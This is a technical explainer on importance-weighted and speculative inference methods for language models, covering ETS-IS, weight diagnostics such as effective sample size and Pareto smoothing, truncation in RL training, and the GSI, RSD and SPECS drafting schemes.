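Fast-dLLM, the proposal for LLaDA-8B, runs the same network with the two shortcuts described earlier. It generates the text in blocks and refreshes its stored calculations when each block is complete. Within a block, it fills every position where the model's confidence exceeds a threshold, so the number of tokens filled varies from pass to pass. A strict threshold would prevent the error in the two-word example, because neither word starts with more than 50% confidence.

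Li and colleagues' equation for ETS-IS doesn't clip or length-normalise the weights. For LLaDA, they say only that they treat the distribution induced by Fast-dLLM as the proposal. They don't explain how to calculate its ratio to the ordinary LLaDA distribution, and the code's documentation doesn't either. It is therefore unclear which ratio the LLaDA experiments used, or whether the code clips or length-normalises any weights.

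The obvious substitutes for the exact ratio, such as a ratio of training bounds, would not work well here. The bound depends on the network and not on the filling rule, so it would not account for the parallel filling. Apart from the effect of the stored calculations, p_ref and q would have the same bound, so every weight would be 1.

In principle, one can compare the probabilities of the path that Fast-dLLM took. If the sampler draws a token at every masked position and keeps the most confident ones, the probability of one pass is the product of the kept tokens' probabilities and the chance that every other position drew a less confident token, all of which can be computed from the network's predictions. But the ordinary LLaDA rule fills a fixed number of positions per pass. If it fills one and Fast-dLLM fills three, the path has zero probability under p_ref, even when p_ref could easily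 have generated the same text, so nearly every weight would be zero.

There is a way to compare texts without summing over all paths. After q has written a text x along some path, draw a second path to x at random from a helper distribution h_ref, and compute

[p_ref(second path) / h_ref(second path | x)] · [h_q(first path | x) / q(first path)]

where h_q is another distribution over paths to x, restricted to paths that q can take. The first factor averages to p_ref(x), provided that h_ref covers all of p_ref's paths to x. The second factor makes each text count once in total, however many paths q has to it. The product is an unbiased replacement for the weight, and ETS-IS can use it because its energies only need to be right on average. The drawback is extra variance, since the two helper distributions would have to match the real paths closely.

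*RNE* (He, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, 2025) develops a general framework based on density ratios between path distributions, and the later version (He, 2026) covers both discrete and continuous diffusion models. *RFG* (2026) also uses a likelihood ratio between two diffusion models, but as a score for guiding partially masked answers, and such a score can be useful without being an unbiased weight.

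Dang and colleagues avoid the ratio by drawing proposals from the diffusion model itself, so the model's probabilities cancel and the weights contain only rewards. Their sampler therefore works with any rule for filling positions, including LLaDA's, as does ETS without a separate proposal model. For Fast-dLLM, the alternative is to use its completions without weights and accept some bias, which may be small if the shortcuts rarely change the answer.

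### Length-normalised scores

Dividing a log weight by the number of tokens makes the weights vary much less but removes most of the correction. In the five-token example, the weight falls from 4.05 to exp(1.40/5) ≈ 1.32. For a 448-token completion, a log weight of 2 becomes less than 0.005, so the estimate is close to the unweighted average over samples from q.

Length normalisation is reasonable when the aim is to rank texts. In *Off-the-Shelf LLMs as Process Scorers* (2026), a small model writes several chunks of fixed length, and a large model scores them without generating any text. One of the two selection rules picks the chunk with the highest length-normalised log-probability under the large model. This rule searches for text that is likely under the large model. It doesn't estimate an average under that model, because it doesn't correct for how often the small model writes each chunk.

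### When the proposal model casts the votes

If a majority vote picks the wrong answer because q supplied the answers, the weights can't correct it. Suppose p_ref gives the correct answer to a problem 50% of the time and one particular wrong answer 20% of the time, while q gives them 25% and 35% of the time. In a majority vote over 45 independent completions from q, the wrong answer beats the correct one about 80% of the time and then earns the reward of 1. The weights for the two answers are 2 and 0.57 (assuming that only the answer affects the weight), and they correctly reduce the wrong answer's share from 35% to 20%. The resulting energy is an accurate estimate of how well p_ref would do at producing the wrong answer.

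When q's most likely answer is wrong, adding votes makes that answer more likely to win. Li and colleagues prove that if the correct answer is the most likely one, the chance that another answer wins falls exponentially with the number of independent votes. The same mathematics applies when the most likely answer is wrong. In the example, the wrong answer wins about 93% of the time with 135 votes.

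The number 135 comes from the GSM8K settings, where ETS-IS uses four guidance steps, with 15 candidates per step and three completions per candidate. Li and colleagues cache every extracted answer and count it again in later votes. By the last step, where p_ref has written the candidates in full, the cache already holds the 135 answers that q finished in the first three steps. These votes are not independent, because an early majority affects which candidate the method selects, and that candidate's completions then add votes for the same answer.

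Counting each vote in proportion to its weight would restore the correct majority in this example. With real completions, the weighted majority might also be wrong, because a single completion with a huge weight could decide it. At a χ² of 0.01 per token, the average squared weight over 448 tokens is 86, so 45 weighted votes are about as informative as half of one unweighted vote from p_ref. A reward that doesn't depend on the sampler, such as a set of program tests, avoids the problem.

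Li and colleagues compared rewards on GSM8K, and their results show roughly how much the vote matters. The table shows Qwen3-8B's accuracy, which is 89.39% without guidance. The first three rewards measure the model's confidence in its own text: its average log-probability, how concentrated its predictions are (negative entropy), and how far they are from a uniform distribution (self-certainty).

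| Reward | ETS | ETS-IS | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 88.70 | 88.40 | 0.30 |
| Negative entropy | 89.54 | 88.93 | 0.61 |
| Self-certainty | 89.46 | 88.93 | 0.53 |
| Majority vote | 94.22 | 91.81 | 2.41 |
| True answer | 97.57 | 95.00 | 2.57 |

The confidence rewards barely improved on the unguided model, so there was little gain for the substitution to reduce. The losses mentioned earlier, shown in the last two rows, suggest that the vote isn't the main cause. Noise in the weights is a more likely explanation, since each energy is estimated from only three completions.

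With 1,319 problems, each loss has a standard error of up to about 1 point if the runs are independent, so the comparison could easily miss a one-point effect from voting. GSM8K also favours voting, because Qwen3-1.7B answers 69% of its problems correctly on its own, and its most common answer will usually be right. On MATH500 it answers only 37% correctly, so a vote among its completions is more likely to pick a wrong answer. Li and colleagues don't report a comparison with true answers for MATH500.

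## Detecting and limiting extreme weights

ETS-IS can select almost at random if one or two weights are far larger than the rest, even when all the weights are computed correctly. Several checks on the weights detect this problem and need little compute, but none can detect a good completion that the proposal model q never generates. The usual remedies shrink the largest weights. This makes the energies less noisy but biases them, and the bias can do more harm than the noise did.

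### The average raw weight

The weights should average 1 under q, so the simplest check is to average them over many completions before dividing them by their sum. An average well above 1 usually means the log-probabilities are wrong, as with the mismatched temperatures described earlier. A low average can mean q's sampling settings exclude text that p_ref can generate. In the earlier top-p example, where q could generate only 11% of p_ref's completions, the weights would average 0.11.

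Checking that the weights average about 1 works best on short completions. With a χ² of 0.01 per token, the average of 450 weights has a standard error of 0.04 for 64-token completions and 0.43 for 448-token ones. At the longer length, a typical weight is only about 0.11, and rare large weights bring the average up to 1. A small sample will therefore often average well below 1 even when everything is correct.

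### Effective sample size

The average gives no information about how evenly the weights are spread. The effective sample size does:

effective sample size = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

The effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. It equals the number of completions when all the weights are the same and approaches 1 when a single weight dominates. If one of eight completions has a weight of 6 and the other seven have weights of 0.2, the average weight is 0.93, close to its expected value of 1. But the effective sample size is 7.4²/36.28 ≈ 1.5, so the eight completions give about as much information as one and a half equally weighted ones.

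This formula ignores the rewards. For candidate A in the two-candidate example, the effective sample size in a large sample is half of K whether the proposal model solves the problem 20% or 90% of the time, although the 90% proposal is far better. Replacing w with w · exp(r/λ) gives an effective sample size of 24% of K for the 20% proposal and 99.7% of K for the 90% proposal.

Another limitation, noted by Zhou, Shao and colleagues (2026) in *AIS*, is that the effective sample size doesn't show whether the samples need correcting at all, so they also track the average absolute difference between the two models' log-probabilities. The small K in ETS-IS is a further problem. With three completions, the effective sample size can only lie between 1 and 3, so it has to be averaged over many candidates to be of much use.

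### The tail index

A bigger sample might contain weights much larger than any in the current one. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2015) estimates how heavy the upper tail is by fitting a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest weights. Its shape parameter, k, is the tail index. Only moments of order below 1/k are finite, so the variance is infinite when k exceeds 0.5.

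In their simulations, plain importance sampling was very stable when the estimate of k was below 1/3 and became much noisier as k approached 0.5. Between 0.5 and 0.7, smoothed weights still gave usable results. Above 0.7, convergence was impractically slow, and their software issues a warning. The weights of language models normally have finite variance, as explained earlier, so here the estimate of k describes how the weights behave at the sample sizes in use.

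The fit needs many more weights than one candidate provides. The method uses the largest min(S/5, 3√S) of S weights, which is nine when S = 45. It also pulls the estimate towards 0.5, as if ten more tail observations supported that value. A raw estimate of 0.9 therefore becomes 0.69 with 45 weights, which passes the test, but 0.86 with 1,000 weights, which fails. Pooling weights from the same guidance step across about 25 prompts is one way to get enough.

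Vehtari and colleagues also recommend fitting the tail of the weighted quantity, here w · exp(r/λ). At low λ, this mostly checks the weights of the solved completions.

### Completions that q never writes

All three checks use only completions sampled from q, so they can pass even when the estimate is badly wrong. In the earlier example, p_ref takes a reasoning step 20% of the time and q takes it once in 1,000. A sample of 64 completions from q usually misses the step, and every weight is then 0.80. The average weight is only a little low, the effective sample size is 64 out of 64, and the weights have no tail. If the step is the only way to solve the problem, then at λ = 0.1 such a sample gives an estimated energy of 0.80, while the true energy is about 4,406.

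The effective sample size looks perfect because the sample is missing the one kind of completion that would have lowered it. Likewise, removing the weight of 6 from the eight-weight example leaves seven weights with an effective sample size of 7.

### Comparing with reference completions

Detecting this failure takes completions from p_ref. It would defeat the purpose to generate them for every prompt, but a small test set is enough to assess a pair of models:

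1. Choose about 50 typical prompts and have p_ref write ten candidates for each at an early guidance step, where completions are longest.
2. Estimate each candidate's energy from 64 completions by p_ref.
3. Estimate the same energies from K completions by q, and repeat this several times with new completions.
4. Convert both sets of energies to selection probabilities, and compare the ranking of the candidates and the average probability that each receives.

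Two sets of reference completions would also disagree somewhat, so the comparison needs a baseline. Repeating step 3 with K completions from p_ref shows how much of the disagreement comes from the small sample and how much from the change of model.

The test uses 32,000 completions sampled from p_ref. Scoring them under q also gives their weights, including the large weights that q's own samples tend to miss.

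This check can also miss solutions that p_ref rarely produces. If p_ref solves a problem from some candidate only 1% of the time, 64 completions will contain no solution about half the time. The result also applies only to prompts like those in the test set. If q fails the test at the early steps, p_ref can generate the completions for those steps, and q can generate the shorter ones for later steps.

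### What a cap does to the energies

No modification of the weights can correct for a proposal that is too far from the target, according to *An importance sampling approach for reliable and efficient inference* (2022). The remedies below are for proposals that produce the right completions but with very uneven weights.

Truncation replaces each weight w by min(w, c) for some cap c. This lowers the expected energy by

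E_q[max(w − c, 0) · exp(r/λ)]

so the bias is always downward and comes from completions that p_ref favours most strongly relative to q. For candidate A, the weights are 3 for a solved completion and 0.5 for a failed one. A cap of 2 changes only the first, and the average estimated energy becomes

0.2 · 2 · 7.39 + 0.8 · 0.5 · 1 = 3.36

instead of 4.83. The variance of one weighted term falls from 75.1 to 32.6.

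The table compares the cap with other ways of shrinking the weights. The last column gives the chance of selecting a candidate like A from an unlimited pool that is half like A and half like B. B's weights are all 1, so none of these methods affects B.

| Weights used | Solved, failed | A's average energy | Variance of one term | Mean squared error, K = 3 | A's kind selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
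| Exact | 3, 0.5 | 4.83 | 75.1 | 25.0 | 62% |
| Capped at 2 | 2, 0.5 | 3.36 | 32.6 | 13.1 | 53% |
| Averaged with 1 | 2, 0.75 | 3.56 | 31.5 | 12.1 | 55% |
| Square root | 1.73, 0.71 | 3.13 | 23.4 | 10.7 | 52% |
| None | 1, 1 | 2.28 | 6.5 | 8.7 | 44% |

At K = 3, using no weights gives the lowest mean squared error, but that row is the only one in which the method selects the worse candidate more often. Mean squared error is therefore a poor guide for choosing a cap. It counts all the noise in each energy, although much of that noise averages out over the candidates, while the bias against A does not. Even when A and B are the only candidates, the cap lowers A's chance of selection from 47% to 44%.

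This example is unfavorable to the remedies because its weights differ only between solved and failed completions, so all their variation is useful information. In real completions, much of the variation comes from wording that doesn't affect success. If all of it came from such wording, with a χ² of 0.01 per token over 448 tokens and K = 3, then κ, the average squared energy estimate divided by the square of the average estimate, would be about 29. Taking the square root of every weight would reduce κ to 1.7. The energies of all candidates with completions of the same length would shrink by the same factor, which cancels at selection.

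The cap can also depend on the sample size. Vehtari and colleagues describe a rule that Edward Ionides introduced in 2008, which sets the cap at √S times the average of the S weights. The cap rises as the sample grows, so the bias eventually disappears. For 45 pooled weights that average 1, the cap is 6.7, which would leave candidate A's weights unchanged.

### Smoothing and tempering

Truncation gives all the largest weights the same value. Pareto smoothing instead spreads them out according to the fitted tail. If the M largest weights lie above a threshold u, the z-th smallest of them becomes

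u + (σ/k) · [(1 − (z − 1/2)/M)^(−k) − 1]

where σ is the fitted scale. The method then limits every weight to the largest raw weight in the sample. The order of the weights stays the same, and in Vehtari and colleagues' experiments the bias was smaller than with truncation, particularly for k above 0.5. The smoothed energies are still not exactly unbiased, and the method needs the same large samples as the tail index. With three completions per candidate, it could only work on weights pooled across candidates.

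Tempering raises each weight to a power a between 0 (no correction) and 1 (full correction). With a = 1/2, squaring the tempered weight gives back the original weight, so the average squared weight is exactly 1 at any length. But tempering also introduces a bias that depends on how much the models disagree. With the same χ² of 0.01 per token, square-root weights average 0.57 over 448 tokens and 0.69 over 300, so a candidate with shorter completions gains an advantage of about 20%.

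The power can be tuned on a small set of prompts. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) does something similar to choose among finished answers. It takes each answer's likelihood under four small language models, raises each likelihood to its own power, and multiplies the results. It fits the four powers on 200 GSM8K problems to maximise accuracy. On the other 1,119 problems, this raised accuracy from 43.7% to 60.1% when Gemma-3-1B generated the answers. When Phi-3.5-mini, the strongest of the four, generated them, accuracy rose only from 81.5% to 83.9%, slightly below the best form of best-of-n. These powers are used to pick correct answers, not to estimate an average under one model, but the result suggests that 200 prompts can be enough to set a few parameters.

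Wang and colleagues divide each log-likelihood by the answer's length so that longer answers aren't penalised. Dividing the log of an importance weight by the completion's length of T tokens is tempering with a = 1/T, which removes nearly all of the correction. If candidate A were 200 tokens long, its weight of 3 would become 1.0055.

### Weighting in blocks

Weighting in stages, as in sequential Monte Carlo, keeps the full correction. After each short block of text, the sampler weights the K partial completions and resamples them in proportion to their weights. A candidate's estimated energy is

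(average weight in block 1) · … · (average weight in block B) · (average of exp(r/λ) at the end)

This estimate is unbiased for any K as long as the sampler keeps the average weights. If it discards them after resampling, the energies become self-normalised and biased.

If the blocks are independent and each has the same divergence χ²_block, the part of the relative variance that comes from the weights is

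(1 + χ²_block/K)^B − 1

For 448 tokens split into seven blocks of 64, with a χ² of 0.01 per token, this is 5.2 at K = 3, compared with 28 for a single weight per completion. At K = 20, it is 0.36, compared with 4.3 for a single weight.

However, q has to pause after every block while p_ref scores the text, which reduces the speedup. Resampling three completions also often leaves copies of just one or two. Because the resampling follows p_ref's probabilities and not the reward, it may discard the only completion that was on its way to a correct answer. *Exploring Pareto smoothing in sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) combines the two ideas by smoothing the weights inside the sampler. This may help with a few extreme weights, but the estimate is no longer exactly unbiased.

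### Evidence from reinforcement learning

Most experience with truncated weights on language models comes from reinforcement learning, where a fast inference engine generates the training answers and a separate training engine computes the updates. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed that, even with identical parameters, the two engines can assign very different probabilities to the same token, in some cases 1 and 0. Their remedy, truncated importance sampling, multiplies each token's contribution to the update by min(w, C), where w is the training engine's probability for the token divided by the inference engine's. It improved training on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and several training frameworks adopted it within weeks.

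Quantisation widens the gap between the engines. Liu, Yao and colleagues found that training on answers from 8-bit models worked as well as training on answers from 16-bit models when both used truncated importance weights. *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch in Modern RL Systems* also finds that truncating these weights stabilises training under aggressive quantisation.

Zhou and colleagues found a less complete recovery. They trained Qwen3-8B on answers from an 8-bit copy of the model, with these results (accuracy in per cent):

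| Answers written in | Weights | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | None | 89.84 | 76.80 | 36.70 |
| 8-bit | None | 87.65 | 75.80 | 26.81 |
| 8-bit | Truncated | 88.63 | 76.20 | 34.23 |
| 8-bit | Adaptive | 89.99 | 77.00 | 43.33 |

The adaptive weight is 1 + α · (min(w, C) − 1), where α sets the strength of the correction for each batch. Zhou and colleagues start from an ideal α of b² / (b² + v), where b is the bias without weights and v is the variance with weights. For candidate A, this would give α = 0.21 with three completions and 0.90 with a hundred. Neither b nor v can be observed during training, so the method lowers α when the weights are uneven or amplify the noise in the updates, and raises it when the models' log-probabilities differ more. The adaptive method's lead over 16-bit training on AIME 2025 is only two of the 30 problems.

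No fixed cap worked well throughout training. In a run with LLaDA-8B, a cap of 10 let the weights become very uneven, a cap of 2 suppressed too much of the correction, and a cap of 5 fell in between. Without any correction, the effective sample size dropped from over 95% of the sample to below 70% during training. *Beyond Precision* (2026) also finds that the mismatch grows with the optimisation itself, and that training with clipped or masked weights can still collapse if it runs long enough. ETS-IS is less exposed to this problem because neither model changes during decoding.

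For Qwen3-8B, the 8-bit copy wrote answers only 1.13 times as fast as the 16-bit model at a batch size of 4 and 1.28 times as fast at 8. As a proposal model for estimating energies, such a copy would save time only if its weights raised the variance by less than 28%, and the time needed for scoring would lower that limit.

### Where the cap should fall

Limiting the wrong weights can sharply reduce accuracy. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks. A tiny numerical difference can change which subnetworks a token passes through, so the training and inference engines occasionally disagree by a large amount. On one trained model, weights above 1 accounted for 99.96% of the variance. Raising the small weights therefore barely reduces the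 variance, and when Yu and colleagues tried it, average accuracy fell from 34.78% to 6.01%.

They argue that a fixed cap mostly truncates tokens the model is uncertain about, because a given disagreement changes the ratio much more for those tokens. Their method sets the cap at 1 + 2.3 · (1 − p), where p is the training engine's probability for the token. The cap is 1.23 at p = 0.9 and 3.07 at p = 0.1. A fixed cap of 1.13, which truncates about as many tokens, reduced average accuracy to 8.88%.

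The table gives average accuracy on five maths benchmarks after training on GSM8K. Masking means dropping tokens or answers whose weights fall outside a permitted range.

| Correction | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.99 | 35.83 | 68.26 |
| Exact token weights | 32.48 | 35.47 | 68.72 |
| Token weights, fixed cap | 31.40 | 36.02 | 69.14 |
| Token weights, masked | 34.18 | 36.73 | 68.99 |
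| Token weights, cap set by confidence | 34.78 | 37.16 | 69.88 |
| Whole-answer weights, capped | 32.28 | 35.95 | 68.99 |
| Whole-answer weights, masked | 31.15 | 36.10 | 68.68 |

Each figure is an average of three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.15 to 2.5 points, so many of the differences could be due to chance. In these experiments, the engines run the same model, and most large weights come from numerical discrepancies. But when a 1.7-billion-parameter model stands in for an 8-billion-parameter one, large weights often reflect real differences in ability, and truncating them discards information needed to estimate the energies.

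### Token-level and sequence-level weights

Researchers disagree about whether to weight each token separately or the whole answer at once. A token's own ratio corrects for how likely that token was given the text before it, but not for how likely that earlier text was. The product of all the ratios corrects for both, but its variance grows exponentially with the answer's length.

Zheng, Dang and colleagues (2025), of Alibaba's Qwen team, defend the token-level approach as a first-order approximation to the sequence-level objective. The approximation is accurate only when the engines agree closely and the model has changed little since it wrote the answers, because it relies on a product of ratios close to 1 being roughly 1 plus the sum of their deviations from 1. With 448 tokens and a ratio of 1.005 for each, the product is 9.3 but the approximation gives 3.2.

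Li and Liu (2025) argue instead that only sequence-level weights remove the bias, and that truncating them gives a better trade-off between bias and variance. The argument grew out of failed training runs. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) describe four runs with Qwen3-14B-Base that learned steadily and then collapsed, and standard fixes didn't help. They trace the collapses to the mismatch between engines and recommend masking whole answers. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* adds a theoretical argument. Classical error bounds grow with the square of the answer's length, and the paper's tighter bounds depend on the largest divergence at any token, which clipping individual tokens can't control.

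One version of masking, used in DeepSeek-V3.2, filters answers by their length-normalised ratio instead of weighting them by it. This avoids penalising long answers for their length, but the test is lenient. The answer in the last example has a normalised ratio of only 1.005, even though its total weight is 9.3.

Yu and colleagues' results don't settle the dispute, since neither side's approach is consistently better. Their training data was GSM8K, whose solutions are fairly short, while the case for sequence-level weights is strongest for long answers. *Training-Inference-Mismatch*, a user guide for the Swift training framework, leaves the choice open. It offers truncation and masking at either level and recommends monitoring the average weight, the effective sample size and the share of weights the cap affects.

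ETS-IS has fewer options for weighting than reinforcement learning, where an update is a sum over tokens and each term can have its own weight. An energy depends on a reward for the whole completion, so estimating it without bias requires the whole completion's weight. Capping each token's ratio before multiplying would introduce a bias that compounds with length. If the cap removed 0.1% of the average weight at each token, the estimated energy would fall by 26% over 300 tokens and 36% over 448.

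### Greedy completions

The strongest evidence for accepting bias comes from diffusion language models. Dang and colleagues estimate the reward of a partly masked text by filling in the remaining positions and scoring the result. They compared random filling, which gives unbiased but noisy estimates, with beam sampling, which keeps only the most probable fillings. Keeping just one filling, which is greedy decoding, gave the best trade-off between accuracy and computation. Keeping more fillings improved accuracy, but using the same computation for additional partial texts helped more.

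Beam sampling sometimes did much better than random filling. One test used FK-Steering, an existing particle method, to steer MDLM, a diffusion language model, toward grammatical sentences. Random filling produced acceptable sentences 48.4% of the time with 4 particles, 76.2% with 16 and 83.1% with 64. Beam sampling raised these figures to 66.6%, 94.8% and 97.8%. With a sampler that can also revise words it has already filled in, the gap at 64 particles shrank from 14.7 percentage points to 4.6, with random filling at 92.9% and beam sampling at 97.5%. In the sentiment test, both methods reached about 99% with 64 particles, which left little room for a difference.

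These texts were at most 50 tokens long, and a classifier scored them. A greedy estimate is more likely to mislead when the reward depends on a long calculation. Suppose the greedy completion is correct whenever p_ref would solve the problem more than half the time. If p_ref succeeds 60% of the time with candidate A and 30% with candidate B, A gets the full energy of 7.39 and B gets 1. The method then selects A 88% of the time, instead of the 62% that the expected energies would give, so it ranks the two correctly but exaggerates the difference. It also can't distinguish A from a candidate that succeeds 95% of the time.

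A greedy completion from q would take even less compute, because it needs no importance weight and so no scoring pass by p_ref. It would rank candidates by whether q can finish them, which is the error the weights are meant to correct. But with only three completions per candidate, the weighted energies are so noisy that the greedy ranking might still be closer to the correct one. Dang and colleagues used the same model to write and complete the text, so their result doesn't show which ranking is closer. The test with reference completions could show this if it also estimated the energies using greedy completions from q.

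## Letting the proposal model write the answer

In ETS-IS, the reference model p_ref still writes every word of the answer, which limits how much time the proposal model q can save. Guided Speculative Inference (GSI; Geuter et al., ICLR 2026) avoids this limit by using text written by q in the answer. GSI uses the importance weights to help choose that text, while ETS-IS uses them only to correct an estimate.

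GSI uses a process reward model, which scores each reasoning step of an unfinished answer, to give every candidate step a reward between 0 and 1 without running trial completions.

### One step of GSI

A reasoning step ends at a blank line. GSI generates each one as follows:

1. The proposal model q writes n drafts of the next step.
2. The process reward model gives each draft a reward r, and p_ref scores the draft's text, which yields its importance weight w.
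3. Each draft's adjusted reward is r + (1/β) · log w, where β = 1/λ.
4. GSI selects one draft with probability proportional to exp(β · adjusted reward).
5. If the selected draft's adjusted reward is at least a threshold u, GSI adds the draft to the answer. Otherwise it discards all n drafts, p_ref writes n new ones, and soft best-of-n selects one of these by its plain reward.

The second half of step 5 is the fallback. There is no threshold for the text it produces.

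The selection probabilities in step 4 are proportional to w · exp(βr), the same product that ETS-IS averages over completions. The table shows this calculation for four made-up drafts with β = 20 and u = 0.5, the values Geuter and colleagues use.

| Draft | Reward | log w | Adjusted reward | Chance of selection | Chance using reward alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | −6.0 | 0.65 | 0.3% | 67% |
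| 2 | 0.90 | 0.4 | 0.92 | 60% | 24% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.0 | 0.90 | 40% | 9% |
| 4 | 0.30 | 2.0 | 0.40 | 0.002% | 0.0002% |

Draft 1 has the highest reward, but p_ref is about 400 times less likely than q to write it, so GSI almost never selects it. The first three drafts all have adjusted rewards above 0.5, so GSI keeps whichever of them it selects.

Suppose that every log w were lower by 10, perhaps because p_ref usually generates quite different wording for this step. The chances of selection would stay the same, because they depend only on the ratios between the weights, and a factor shared by all the drafts cancels. But the threshold test depends on the absolute size of the weights. Every adjusted reward would fall by 0.5, and GSI would reject whichever draft it selected.

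This makes longer steps more likely to fail. Over drafts from q, log w averages −KL(q ‖ p_ref), which is never positive and becomes more negative as steps get longer. With the per-token χ² of 0.05 used in earlier examples, the average is about −2.6 for a 100-token step, which lowers the adjusted reward by 0.13. Selecting among several drafts offsets this because it favours large weights. In the experiments, GSI with Qwen2.5-Math rejected 35% of steps when q wrote one draft and 18% when it wrote 16.

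GSI's target is a tilted distribution for each step, proportional to p_ref(step) · exp(βr). This matches the tilted distribution over whole answers only if exp(βr) is proportional to the energy after the step, which an ordinary process reward model doesn't guarantee. With the earlier success rates of 60% and 10%, the energies differ by a factor of about six. If the reward is the success rate itself and β = 20, exp(βr) differs by a factor of exp(10), or about 22,000.

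### What the fallback does to the distribution

With enough drafts, GSI without the fallback comes as close as desired to the tilted distribution for a step, p_tilt. This is the guarantee in Geuter and colleagues' first theorem, and it doesn't cover the full algorithm. Their proof of a second theorem gives the full algorithm's output. Let R be the chance that GSI rejects the selected draft. A step y whose adjusted reward is at least u has probability

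draft(y) + R · fallback(y)

and a step below the threshold has probability

R · fallback(y)

where draft(y) and fallback(y) are the chances of selecting y from q's drafts and from p_ref's.

As n grows, both of these chances approach p_tilt(y). Let a be the total probability that p_tilt gives to steps below the threshold, so that R approaches a. In the limit, steps above the threshold have 1 + a times their correct probability, and steps below it have only a times theirs. The total variation distance from p_tilt is the excess on the steps above the threshold:

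a · (1 − a)

GSI outputs a step below the threshold only if it selects one twice in a row. When a = 0.1, such steps therefore appear 1% of the time instead of 10%, and the distance is 0.09. KL(p_tilt ‖ output), the divergence in the first theorem, is then at least about 0.14, no matter how many drafts q writes.

GSI with Qwen2.5-Math rejected 6.4% of steps when using 256 drafts. If that is close to the limit, the distance from the target averages at most 0.06 per step. The error favours steps with higher adjusted rewards, which may help accuracy even though it moves the output away from the target.

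GSI could keep the fallback without this distortion by basing that decision on all n drafts together, for example on their effective sample size divided by n. For large n, this ratio would settle at a fixed value for a given step, so GSI would always take the same branch at that step, and both branches approach p_tilt. Geuter and colleagues didn't try such a test.

### A guarantee on reward

The second theorem does cover the fallback, but it concerns expected reward. Let r* be the true quality that the reward model tries to measure, with a maximum of 1. The theorem states that GSI's average r* falls short of the average under p_tilt by at most

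(1/√n) · [√p · exp(β) · √(χ² + 1) + (1 − p)^(1/4) · √(V + 1)]

Here p is the chance of accepting the selected draft, χ² is the divergence from p_ref to q, and V is the relative variance of exp(βr) under p_ref. The proof assumes that soft best-of-n with p_ref has a higher average r* on steps above the threshold than on all steps, and that its steps are above the threshold at least as often as GSI's selected drafts are.

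The theorem limits only how far GSI's expected r* can fall below the target's. Geuter and colleagues also state that the difference in expected r* goes to zero, but in the limiting distribution GSI's expected r* can remain above the target's. If steps above the threshold average 0.9 and steps below it average 0.3, then with a = 0.1 the excess is 0.09 · 0.6, or about 0.05.

At the settings used, the bound is too loose to be informative. With β = 20, χ² = 2, p = 0.9 and n = 256, it allows a shortfall of about 50 million, although r* can't exceed 1. Most of this comes from exp(β), which has the same origin as the exp(2β) in the first theorem.

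### Accepting drafts on reward alone

Reward-guided speculative decoding (RSD), from Liao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding for Efficient LLM Reasoning*, leaves out the likelihoods. The small model writes one step and the process reward model scores it. If the reward is at least δ, usually 0.7, RSD keeps the step. Otherwise the large model writes a replacement. A step y then has probability

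q(y) · [1 if r(y) ≥ δ, otherwise 0] + ν · p_ref(y)

where ν is the chance of rejecting the small model's step. Steps that pass mostly follow the small model's habits, however different these are from the large model's.

RSD's guarantee is that its expected reward is at least as high as the small model's, provided that the large model's expected reward is too. The improvement over the small model is

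Cov_q(acceptance, r) + ν · (E_ref[r] − E_q[r])

Acceptance never becomes less likely as the reward rises, so neither the covariance nor the second term can be negative. As Geuter and colleagues point out, this doesn't guarantee an improvement over the small model. But RSD can also beat the large model. Suppose half of the small model's steps earn 0.9 and half earn 0.3, while the large model averages 0.75. If RSD keeps the steps that earn 0.9 and replaces the rest with the large model's, the average is 0.5 · 0.9 + 0.5 · 0.75 = 0.825.

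A sharp threshold is best by the same reasoning. Rejecting a draft replaces its reward with the large model's average, so it raises the expected reward only if the draft scores below that average. If the large model can write only a limited share of the steps, it should replace the drafts with the lowest rewards. Liao and colleagues prove that a threshold gives the highest expected reward under such a limit. They set the threshold as high as the limit allows, but a threshold above the large model's average would replace drafts that are better than their expected replacements.

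Reward-guided speculative decoding (RSD) is designed to give up fidelity to the large model. Exact speculative decoding discards good text if the large model assigns it low probability, which wastes the time spent generating it. It also keeps accuracy at the large model's level even when the small model is better. On a set of Chinese middle-school problems, for example, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model scored 75.2% and the 7-billion-parameter one scored 72.3%. Speculative decoding with this pair scored 73.3%, and RSD scored 78.2%.

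With a 7-billion-parameter model drafting for a 72-billion-parameter one, RSD scored 88.0% on MATH500, compared with 85.6% for the large model alone, and needed about a quarter as much arithmetic. Across six benchmarks, RSD averaged 72.7% and the large model alone averaged 71.8%. RSD also used the large model on more of the harder problems. With the 1.5B and 7B models, the small model wrote every step for 84% of the easiest MATH500 problems and 19% of the hardest.

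All of this relies on a good reward model. Liao and colleagues also tried RSD on general instructions, where they knew of no process reward model, so they used a reward model designed for finished answers. RSD's responses beat those of a GPT-4 model 18.85% of the time, compared with 7.09% for the small model alone and 24.47% for the large one. They suggest combining the reward with the likelihood ratio when the reward is noisy or the models differ greatly, but don't test this.

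### Choosing the model before drafting

*SPECS* (Cemri, Rajaraman et al., 2025) uses the same weights as GSI but chooses which model will write before that model generates any text. The large model first generates n candidate blocks of text, and SPECS selects one with probability proportional to w · exp(βr), where w = 1 for the large model's own text. Once the best reward among the candidates exceeds a threshold τ, the small model takes over. SPECS always keeps the block it selects, so it never discards a whole set of drafts.

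An experiment with the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models motivated this order. The large model wrote the first eight steps of each solution, and then either the small model or the large one finished it. The small model solved nearly as many problems as the large one when the partial solution had a reward of at least 0.5, but almost none when the reward was lower. Early drafts from a small model are therefore likely to waste time on hard problems.

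The order also helps SPECS reach the right distribution. Whichever model writes the next block, the selection approaches the same tilted distribution as n grows. Switching between models therefore doesn't cause the distortion that GSI's fallback causes.

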